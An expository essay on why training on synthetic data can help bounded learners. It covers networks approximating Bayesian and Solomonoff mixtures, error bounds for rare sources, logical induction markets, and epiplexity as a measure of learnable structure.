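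Suppose the hypotheses are coins, and every bias is equally likely. Among 11 million training sequences, about one million will have seven heads in the first ten tosses, because all eleven possible counts are equally likely. About two thirds of that million continue with another head. Some came from nearly fair coins and others from heavily biased ones, but the network can't tell them apart, so its average loss on them is lowest if it predicts a head with probability 2/3. Bayes' rule gave the same answer, although nobody programmed the rule into the network.

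The general argument takes one line. The first two steps produce a sequence x with probability ξ(x), where ξ is the mixture for that prior. If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), then

average log loss of ρ = average log loss of ξ + KL divergence of ρ from ξ.

The last term is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ, so the best possible network is the Bayesian mixture. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this research by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), gives two conditions for a real network to match the mixture: it must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find the right parameters.

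Every training sequence comes from the learner's own prior and some random bits. The trained parameters are therefore the result of a simulation, and by the earlier proof they contain no information about the world beyond what went into the prior. Training does make the network better at inference. It also avoids the mistake of the learner who counted made-up tosses as evidence about a real coin, because each training sequence comes from a newly drawn coin and the network learns how to respond to tosses in general. If the prior is poor, more training only makes the network imitate it more exactly.

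In small cases, researchers can compare a trained network with the exact mixture. Genewein and colleagues describe coin-toss tests with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. The networks' predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor, and the researchers could match the networks' internal states to the counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. Networks trained on one assumption about when the bias changes did worse on data that followed another, as the exact algorithm does.

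### Random programs as training data

Nobody can compute M, but sampling from it looks easy, since it only requires feeding coin tosses to a universal machine as its program. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such samples to approximate Solomonoff induction. They had to limit the programs' length, running time and output. In theory, a network that reached the lowest possible loss would approach Solomonoff's corrected version of M as they relaxed these limits.

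Their universal machine ran a language with seven instructions, which move a pointer along the memory, raise or lower the number it points to, jump to another point in the program, or print the number. Each random program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The team trained five types of network, including LSTMs and transformers, in three sizes each. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

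Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore drew instructions from a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that this preserves universality if the distribution is computable, gives every finite program some probability, and gives programs probabilities that shrink to zero as their length grows. Changing the distribution amounts to choosing a different universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes how a learner that is unsure which universal prior produced its data would ideally keep a mixture over universal priors, which no computer can calculate either.

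The networks faced three kinds of test:

- **Sources that depend on the last few bits.** Context tree weighting gives the exact mixture here. The largest transformers, trained on such sources, matched it, and the largest LSTMs came close.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.** Networks trained on all fifteen together improved with size, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
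- **New random programs.** Every type of network had a lower loss than a limit calculated from the programs that generated the data, which the networks never saw.

The last result is weaker than it sounds, because a network's loss can be below the upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss and still be many bits higher than the ideal's. The limit follows from dominance and depends on the generating program. Grau-Moya and colleagues call it "rather loose", because other programs may print the same output.

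They also took networks trained only on random programs and tested them on the other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs gained the most on the sources that depend on recent bits. These gains suggest that some of the skill carries over, but they are small. A random program could play chess, but the chance of drawing one that does is tiny, so the networks got almost no practice on most things people want to predict.

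The limits on the programs restrict what the networks can learn. A program that prints all 256 symbols has fewer than four steps for each, and one that needs 1,001 steps before it prints anything never contributes to the training data. Each trained network is also a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a sequence it never learns to predict. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs got worse only gradually. Context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because they had never seen the codes that mark later positions. The theory gives no guarantee for inputs outside the training distribution, where the network's design determines its behavior.

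Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the random programs with small networks with random parameters. Each network turned a random string into a partly predictable one, and other random networks processed some of the results again. Bloem proved that, under certain conditions, each further pass yields a mixture that dominates the previous one, though by a constant that can shrink quickly. He then trained a transformer on about 20 million such strings and tested how well it predicted English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which it had seen.

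It did much better on them than random guessing, which scores eight bits per character. It also beat simple models that counted which characters follow which in the same passage, and larger transformers did better still. Since it had not been trained on English or German, its skill had to be more general, such as predicting that characters common early in a text will stay common later. But it failed on some easy patterns, including one in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. When Bloem then trained it on real text, it reached its best performance about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch. Because the earlier training took 20 million artificial examples, it is worthwhile only if the network is reused for many later tasks.

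Random programs can also teach a network to follow instructions. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random, meaningless programs step by step. It could then execute human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication. This is easier than induction because the network receives the program as input and does not have to infer it from the output.

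### Prior-fitted networks

A narrower prior can make the method more useful. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks, which learn from whole artificial data sets. The prior generates a data set of inputs and answers, the training procedure hides some of the answers, and the network predicts them from the rest. Given a real data set, the trained network predicts an unknown answer in a single pass. The method requires only samples from the prior, whereas the usual approximations to Bayes' rule also need formulas for certain probabilities.

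Müller and colleagues first tried a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth curves for which the exact answer is known. The network's estimates and error margins were almost identical to the exact ones. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard methods did, and it was more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other. These speedups exclude training time. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the method moves the computation needed for inference into this one-time training.

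The best-known successor is TabPFN, which makes predictions from small tables of data (Hollmann et al., *Nature*, 2025). Bloem calls the results of this approach remarkably strong and notes that they depend on a carefully designed prior. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) cites work on similar networks that predict how RNA folds and make predictions from genomes.

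How closely a network matches the mixture depends on the prior. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer in tests where the prior contained only two, five or ten possibilities. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), matching became harder as the prior gained components and the data gained dimensions. Both papers used priors tiny compared with M.

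A network can also amortize other slow calculations. Genewein and colleagues describe a transformer trained on positions from 10 million chess games, which a strong chess program had evaluated by searching ahead. The largest version solved 95.4 percent of a set of puzzles without searching, but it could not fully match the program it imitated.

### What a small average gap allows

No trained network will match its mixture exactly, so it matters how much a small mismatch costs. Let η be the extra log loss of the network compared with the mixture, added up over a whole sequence and averaged over sequences drawn from the prior. Li and Teng prove that for a source with prior weight w, the network's expected total squared error is at most

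1.10 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For the exact mixture, the bound is 0.69 · log₂(1/w). Both bounds include the error on both possible bits, so they are double Hutter's figures. The table uses η = 0.01 bits, about the size of the gap in the tests with changing coins.

| Prior weight of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for a network with a gap of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
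| 2^-10 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2^-20 | 14 | 11,520 |
| 2^-30 | 21 | 11.8 million |

The second term grows so fast because rare sources hardly affect the average loss. A source of weight 2^-20 produces about one training sequence in a million. If the network's loss is 10,000 bits higher on each of those sequences, its average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits.

Li and Teng show that no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor. They take a source that always prints the same sequence, and choose a prefix y of that sequence to which the mixture gives a low probability q. They then build a bad approximation to the mixture. It makes the same predictions except after y, where it gives each of the next N bits of the sequence a probability of one half.

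Each altered prediction adds at most one bit to the loss on average, and only in the fraction q of sequences that begin with y. The N altered predictions therefore add at most qN bits to the average loss, so N can be as large as η/q. But the chosen source always prints y, so every altered prediction applies to its output, and each one adds 1/2 to the squared error. If q is 2^-20 and η is 0.01, the approximation guesses at random for 10,485 bits in a row and has a total squared error of at least about 5,200.

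Under the universal prior, infinitely many sources have a beginning whose probability is about as small as the source's weight. On these sources, an approximation's error can grow in proportion to η · 2^K(μ), where η is the approximation's gap and K(μ) is the source's complexity in bits. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the exact mixture's total error is at most about 693. For some sources of about that complexity, an approximation with a gap of 0.01 bits could have an error with around 300 digits.

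Ordinary testing could easily miss such a failure. If only one sequence in 2^20 is affected, random guessing on all 256 of its bits adds at most 0.00024 bits to the average loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on 6,000 sequences at a time, which gives less than a 1 percent chance of including a given source of weight 2^-20. However, the construction was designed to make the approximation fail. A trained network uses the same parameters for rare and common sources, so learning to predict one kind may help it predict the other. The proof does not establish how often real networks come near the worst case.

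The extra squared error is much smaller when averaged over the prior. Li and Teng prove that this average is at most 0.69 · η, which is about 0.007 in the example. The error of 5,200 on the rare source is consistent with this bound because the source has a prior weight of 2^-20, so it adds only about 0.005 to the average. A network can therefore predict almost as well as the ideal on average and still be useless on a particular source.

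### More practice on rare tasks

In practice, the tasks that matter may not be the ones that the training prior makes common. Li and Teng therefore consider a second prior for testing, which gives each source at most C times its training weight. The average extra error, compared with the exact mixture for the test prior, is then at most

0.69 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))².

Suppose the important tasks together make up 2^-20 of the training prior. If someone tests the network on these tasks alone, C is 2^20 and the limit is about 7,900. If the designer generates extra examples so that the important tasks fill a tenth of the training data, C falls to 10 and the limit to about 3, however rare the tasks were before. The other tasks still fill nine tenths of the data, so the limit for the original prior rises only from 0.007 to about 0.17. The new limits assume that the network gets within 0.01 bits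 of the new mixture, as it did with the old one.

This gives a reason to generate examples of rare but important tasks, even though the examples contain no new facts. The exact mixture can predict a rare source well without training on it, but a network with limited capacity and training can predict it badly with little effect on its average loss. Extra examples increase that effect. The same calculation supports mixing old examples into the data when training an existing network for a new purpose, so that errors on the old tasks still raise the loss.

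The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. Suppose switching between two machines changes the complexity of any source by at most 10 bits, so the weights can differ by a factor of up to 2^20. This adds an average error of at most 14 for the exact mixture. For an approximation with a gap of 0.01 bits, the limit is again 7,900.

Li and Teng suggest training the network to minimize the average square of each sequence's total loss. This gives more weight to a few very large losses and replaces the term η/w in the bound with its square root. That would reduce 10,486 to about 102, though η then measures a different gap and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. If the designer can label the tasks by category during training, the training could instead minimize the gap in the worst category.

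Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them. The rare-sequence construction and the result for averages are short enough to verify by hand.

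## How can thinking alone change a rational belief?

A neural network that trains on invented sequences becomes a better predictor without receiving any new facts about the world. Similarly, mathematicians who finish a proof become sure of a theorem they had only suspected, although they have observed nothing new. Standard probability theory cannot represent this change, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. It leaves out what philosophers call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

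### A distant digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, no amount of thought will tell us what it is. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, we could find the answer ourselves, given enough time.

Before doing any calculation, a sensible person would give a probability of about 1/10 that this digit of π is a 7. After running a program that prints the digits, they would give a probability close to 1 or 0. Probability theory rules out the first answer, although both seem reasonable when given. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a theorem that follows from the definition of π, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore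 be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual defense of these laws is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and people whose probabilities break the laws will accept one. Suppose the digit is a 3. Someone who pays 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7 will lose the 10 cents in every possible world, but the seller can be sure of this only by knowing the digit. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the argument's standard is too strict, because a bookmaker can exploit anyone ignorant of even one logical fact.

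*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) opens with Savage's related complaint that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If naming the digit wins a dollar, a guess is worth 10 cents and a computed answer is worth a dollar, so the computation is worth 90 cents. A reasonable person would do it if the effort cost 20 cents but not if it cost two dollars. This choice doesn't arise for the ideal predictor, which already has the answer.

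### Good, Hacking and Garber

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem on the value of free evidence, pointed out in 1950 that a reasoner must be logically omniscient to satisfy all the laws of probability, and he proposed a weaker requirement. He later called a probability that changes through thought alone "evolving" or "dynamic". His example was chess, where a player's probability that White will win can change with each move they look ahead, though the position on the board stays the same.

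A random 100-digit number has about a one in 230 chance of being prime. If we check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, the probability rises to about one in 53. Ruling out every prime below 100 raises it to about one in 28, and a full primality test would take it to nearly 1 or 0. Each step follows Bayes' rule, with the result of a calculation in place of an observation. The starting probability came from a known fact about how common primes are. Most mathematical conjectures have no such fact to start from, and dynamic probability does not supply one.

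Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Someone can know that A is true and that A implies B without having put the two together. Until they do, they can rationally consider B less probable than A. The laws of probability then apply only to the implications that person has worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their own approach as similar in spirit, but they point out that this kind of proposal removes a constraint on the probability of B until someone proves the implication, without determining what that probability should be in the meantime.

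Daniel Garber approached the subject from the history of science, through a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised in 1980 and that Garber named the problem of old evidence. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein found that year that general relativity gives the right figure, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if a Bayesian is already certain of the evidence, updating on it can't change their beliefs, because it has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis.

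Garber answered in 1983 that Einstein learned a new fact, which was that his theory implies the evidence. Garber treated "the theory implies the evidence" as a separate claim, which can have a probability between 0 and 1 until someone does the calculation. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published in the same volume, describes the problem as the new explanation of common knowledge.

Suppose a physicist gives the new theory a probability of 0.1 and knows that it predicts a specific orbit for Mercury, but has not yet calculated it. If the theory is true, the predicted orbit must match the known one. If the theory is false, the physicist gives a match one chance in 20. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of a match is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. When the calculation shows a match, the probability of the theory rises to 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69, although nobody has made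 a new observation.

This explains why the calculation counted as support, but only for someone who has sensible probabilities about an implication before checking it. Garber showed that such probabilities can be consistent, but not how to find them. His reasoners still have to recognize every truth of elementary logic. Eells later found flaws in both Garber's and Hacking's arguments.

### A market in mathematical claims

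Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning these missing probabilities. It gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities day by day.

The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. The price of a theorem should rise toward a dollar well before the theorem is published.

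Traders influence the prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day, which is a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. It must produce the rule for day n in time polynomial in n, which makes it "efficiently computable". One trader might compare the price of a sentence with that of its double negation and buy whichever is cheaper. Another might look for patterns in the digits of π.

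A trader's shares have a value under each labeling of sentences as true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit on every day and under every such labeling, while its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked at most five dollars and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, spending five dollars. If someone then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars, even if nobody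 ever finds out which sentence is true.

Market prices form a logical inductor if they meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book requirement. A trader with access to a few more facts may make some money, but no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited money at limited risk.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

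Garrabrant and colleagues ensure that such prices exist by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents" could have no price at which traders stop trading. They should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at any other price, because it is then false. If orders change continuously, a trader who would buy at 49 cents and sell at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

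With a single trader, the algorithm sets a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. With several, it balances their orders. Suppose the first trader buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and the second buys 20 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.5, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so their orders cancel. This price is an average of the traders' estimates, 0.7 and 0.4, with twice as much weight on the second. A mixture's prediction is also a weighted average, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty.

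Each day, the full algorithm considers more traders from a list of all efficiently computable ones. It combines them into one "supertrader", which copies a fixed fraction of each trader's orders and stops copying a trader that might have lost more than its budget. Each trader is included many times, with larger budgets and smaller fractions, so a trader stopped under one budget can still be copied under a larger one.

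On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the supertrader's new orders could gain at most 2^-n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These daily limits (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, so the supertrader can never gain more than a dollar in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader would gain a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits, while the budgets kept the losses from all the others small. The supertrader's total gain would then exceed a dollar, which is impossible, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

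### What follows from the criterion

Most properties of logical inductors are proved by showing that a trader could exploit any prices that lacked them. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

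A simpler method could also get every theorem right eventually, by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing this to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors can also anticipate proofs. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof of this. Confirming it takes one day for the first input, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and so on. For each input, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and eventually provable. A trader could buy a share in the nth sentence on day n if its price is below 90 cents, then wait for the program to finish and collect a dollar before buying again. The trader never risks more than 90 cents at a time and gains at least 10 cents each time. These opportunities must therefore run out, so from some day on, the price of the nth sentence on day n is always at least 90 cents. The same argument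 works for 99 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, a rigorous mathematician, working with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one long before he had a proof.

When there is no usable pattern, prices settle on frequencies. If no trader can predict certain very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents and stay near there until a computation reaches the digit. At 8 cents, a trader that always bought would gain two cents a share on average. This matches the answer that seemed reasonable for the 87,653rd digit, but the theorem covers only digits far enough along, not any particular one.

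Results about calibration are weaker when truths come in clumps. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of sentences in which the first stands alone, the next 10 are either all true or all false, the next 100 are either all true or all false, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the groups should give each sentence a probability of one half. But after a large group of truths, far more than half of the sentences so far will have been true, and after a large group of falsehoods, far fewer than half. For such lists, Garrabrant and colleagues can only guarantee that the average error comes close to zero again and again, not that it stays there.

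Logical inductors also have fairly accurate beliefs about their own prices. The price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents. Today's price of a sentence is also close to the inductor's current expectation of its later price. Similarly, a Bayesian's current probability equals the probability they expect to have after seeing new evidence. A reasoner can therefore expect more thinking to change its beliefs, but it can't predict the direction of the change.

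### The link to Solomonoff induction

A logical inductor can also learn about the physical world if its language includes symbols for observed bits, such as "the first bit is 1", and no axioms determine their values. Its limiting prices then dominate the universal semimeasure M, but M does not dominate them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

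That condition matters because only the limit dominates M. A computer can calculate the prices for any given day, but it can't determine how close they are to their limits. As with M, anyone who stops after some number of days therefore has a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats.

The criterion has another limit concerning general laws. In 1964 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner checking more and more cases of a law such as "every number has this property" should approach certainty about the law. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can satisfy this requirement while also becoming fully consistent in the limit. A logical inductor can promptly come to expect each case and still not approach certainty about the law.

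### The price of the method

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It finds prices by brute-force search, and its guarantees take effect only after some unknown number of days. In the example of the slow program, the price eventually stays above 90 cents, but they don't say whether this starts on day 100 or day 10^100. The trader that would correct a mistake may come very late in the list, and until then nothing moves the price toward the correct value.

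Some of this computing time is unavoidable, because a logical inductor has to be slower than every trader it protects against. If its prices for day n could be computed in polynomial time, a trader could calculate in advance that day's price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" and would know whether the sentence was true. The trader could then buy if it was true and sell if it was false, gaining at least 50 cents each time and so exploiting the market. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to trading instead of prediction.

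The method also provides no way to choose which computations to do. Savage's bettor wants to know whether one digit is worth computing, but a logical inductor spreads its effort over every sentence in the language and can't concentrate on the digit that the prize depends on.

### Learning chess by thought

Logical induction covers beliefs about mathematics. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that the same kind of learning should matter for action. He suggests that once an agent understands the rules of chess, its thinking time, rather than the number of physical games it has played, should limit how well it plays. It should discover good strategies by considering possible games, without a designer having to set up practice for it, as designers do for self-play systems.

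Demski made the argument in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents with the tools of learning theory. Kosoy held that one can judge hypotheses by how well they predict observations, so a theory of learning doesn't need logic. Demski replied that an agent's ultimate goal is reward, and it could learn from reward alone. Yet predicting observations helps, even though it is a different task, because it provides much more feedback. An agent can learn a lot about a situation by watching before it acts. Reasoning about invented cases might help in the same way, by teaching the agent about situations before it observes them.

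Kosoy asked how an agent could work out the rules of chess without examples to learn from. Demski agreed that it needs experience of the world, but claimed that this experience might teach it the rules, perhaps indirectly, without teaching it to play well. Kosoy accepted that computation is sometimes the bottleneck, but objected that Demski had not specified exactly what advantage an agent gets from setting itself puzzles. She also doubted that formal proofs had anything to do with that advantage.

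She then sketched an alternative that supports part of his case. In her example, a learner can run any program on a computer for a limited time. A short but slow program describes some part of the learner's environment, and a long but fast program computes the same thing. The learner needs few observations to find the short program, but can't use it in time to act. Finding the long program directly would take a great many observations. Instead, the learner can use its free time to run both programs and learn that their answers agree. It can then trust the fast program without making all those observations.

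Chess roughly fits this description. A program for perfect play can be short, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every line to the end, but it would never finish. A strong practical program may contain millions of bits of knowledge about positions and answer within a second. If a learner had to acquire those bits from records of perfect play, the dominance bound would allow it to lose millions of bits. The bound for the short program might be only a few thousand bits, and the learner could make up the difference by thinking. The fit is imperfect because practical chess programs only approximate perfect play. Kosoy also had not worked out a theorem for either case.

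Demski and Kosoy continued to disagree about computations that the learner lacks the computing power to run. Demski expected that an agent could test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run and then apply them to programs it can't. Kosoy saw merit in this idea but thought her learner could do it without logic. Demski conceded that logical induction isn't feasible and can't be how people judge mathematical claims, but he valued it for clarifying what it means to judge them well.

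The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives a broader account of what she calls learning by thinking, in both people and machines. She distinguishes four forms: explanation, simulation, analogy and reasoning. Someone who tries to explain to a friend how a microwave oven works may discover a gap in their understanding, and a language model may correct its first answer when a user asks it to elaborate. On her account, people can't tell in advance which consequences of their knowledge they will need, so they store what they learn and work out the consequences when a question arises.

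## How can computation create information for a bounded learner?

Computation can remove uncertainty, as when someone works out a digit of π, but it can also create uncertainty for someone who sees only the result. A secure pseudorandom generator, for example, produces output that no fast predictor can predict much better than chance. If it stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, the ideal predictor's total log loss on the output is about 128 bits, plus at most roughly the length of the generator's program. A fast predictor without the seed has a loss of nearly a million bits.

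The entropy of a source is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve on it. Because the generator is deterministic, its output has no more entropy than its 128-bit seed. But for the fast observer, the generator has turned 128 unpredictable bits into nearly a million. Programmers rely on this effect. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

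### Information that an observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier attempt to measure information for limited observers, and it starts from encrypted messages. Suppose an army encrypts a random 1,000-bit message with a 128-bit key. Anyone who intercepts it and can try every key can narrow the message down to at most 2^128 possibilities. The intercepted text therefore has at least 872 bits of mutual information with the message, but an enemy with ordinary computers can use almost none of them.

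The measure begins with a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all networks of a certain design. H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss on Y that any predictor in V achieves without help, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when the predictor also receives X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. With a suitable restriction on V, it becomes R², a standard measure of how well a statistical model fits. Unlike mutual information, usable information can differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. Processing can also increase it, as when decrypting a text makes more of its information usable, an example from *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

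Finzi and colleagues see two gaps in this measure. It limits how a predictor works but not how long it takes to find one, and finding one might require infinite training. It also measures how unpredictable Y remains but not how much the observer had to learn to predict the rest.

### Structure and randomness

To fill these gaps, Finzi and colleagues give the observer a time limit, T. A model is a program that can do two things within T steps: compute the probability of any given string, and generate random strings with those probabilities. For a source of data X, the best model is the program P that minimizes

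length(P) + expected log loss of P on X.

The length of this program, or of the shortest one if several tie, is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and the program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Their sum is the number of bits needed to send the data in two parts, first the model and then whatever the model fails to predict. Statisticians call this way of choosing a model the minimum description length principle.

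The following figures are invented, for a source that produces a million bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Expected log loss in bits | Total | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| A few simple rules | 5,000 | 600,000 | 605,000 | Yes |
| Many detailed rules | 50,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | Yes |
| Still more rules | 200,000 | 480,000 | 680,000 | Yes |
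| Exact simulation of the source | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | No |

The 50,000-bit program has the lowest total among the fast enough programs, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500,000. The 200,000-bit program predicts better, but it is 150,000 bits longer and shortens the encoded data by only 20,000. An observer with enough time to run the exact simulation would find an epiplexity of only 2,000 bits in the same data.

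Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a strictly alternating sequence has very little of either. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* suggests mathematics as an example with a lot of structure. A short program could try all possible strings and output every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts, so an observer with unlimited time needs only a short model. An observer with limited time would probably do better with a long program that stores the most reusable parts of mathematics.

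The idea of separating structure from randomness predates epiplexity. In 1988 Moshe Koppel defined the "sophistication" of a single string as roughly the length of the model in its best two-part description, with no limit on computing time. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to this definition doesn't work. A short, fixed program that runs any other program until a timer stops it would then serve as the model for every string, so no string would have more than a small, constant amount of structure. Epiplexity avoids this by scoring a model on a whole source of data.

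### What the theorems prove

Suppose a generator stretches k random bits into n bits, and for any fast test, the probability of passing differs by at most ε between the generator's output and n coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, the observer sees at least 999,997 bits of randomness and almost no structure to learn.

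The proof turns a good predictor into a test. For any fast model, the test checks whether the model gives a string at least 2^t times the probability that coin tossing would. Because the model's probabilities add up to one, at most a fraction 2^-t of all strings can pass. The generator's outputs must pass with probability at most 2^-t + ε, or the test would distinguish them from coin tosses. This bounds the probability that the model saves at least t bits over coin tossing, and adding up the bounds over all values of t gives an average saving of at most about 1 + nε bits.

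The seed has a time-bounded entropy of about k bits, so the generator increases time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε bits, minus a constant. All of the increase is randomness. The proof assumes that the generator is secure even against fast tests with extra information built in, because the observer's best model might contain a lot of such information. Such generators exist if one-way functions of matching strength exist.

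A computation creates little information for a bounded learner if a short, fast program can undo it. The learner could run that program and apply a model of the original data, so the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy rises by little more than the program's length. Finzi and colleagues conclude that anyone generating training data should use processes without simple, fast inverses. Lacking such an inverse is not enough by itself, since a pseudorandom generator has no fast inverse and a bounded learner can learn nothing from its output.

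Another theorem shows that data with growing epiplexity exist, again assuming secure one-way functions. The proof uses a function F_K with a secret key K of m bits, whose values look random to anyone without the key. Each sample consists of a random string x followed by F_K(x). A program that contains the key can predict F_K(x) perfectly. A program without the key could do nearly as well only by distinguishing F_K from a random function, and any one program can do this for only a tiny fraction of keys. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, so for large m there is some key for which none of them predicts well. The best program for that key must be longer than log₂ m bits.

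This lower bound is weak. With a key of 200,000 bits and samples of about a million bits, log₂ m is only about 18. The best program is at most about as long as one that stores the key, so the theorem allows an epiplexity anywhere from about 18 to about 200,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

### Estimating structure from a training curve

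Nobody can search all programs within a practical time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Counting the bits in a trained network's parameters would greatly overstate its description length, because a much shorter program can often reproduce those parameters. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate how many bits the network absorbed during training.

The simpler method, prequential coding, adds up the difference between the loss at each training step and the final loss. On a graph of loss against training data, this is the area between the curve and its final level. A token is the unit of text or other data that a network predicts. If the loss falls steadily from five bits per token to three over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. With random data the loss never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost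 at once, so both give a small area.

This calculation is not a strict bound. It subtracts one upper estimate from another, and it doesn't guarantee that the program it measures would run within the time limit. Requential coding solves both problems by training a student network entirely on examples generated by a teacher network. A recipient with a copy of the current student can reconstruct the next example from a message of about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, usually far fewer than the example would take. The total length of these messages gives the length of an actual program for the trained student.

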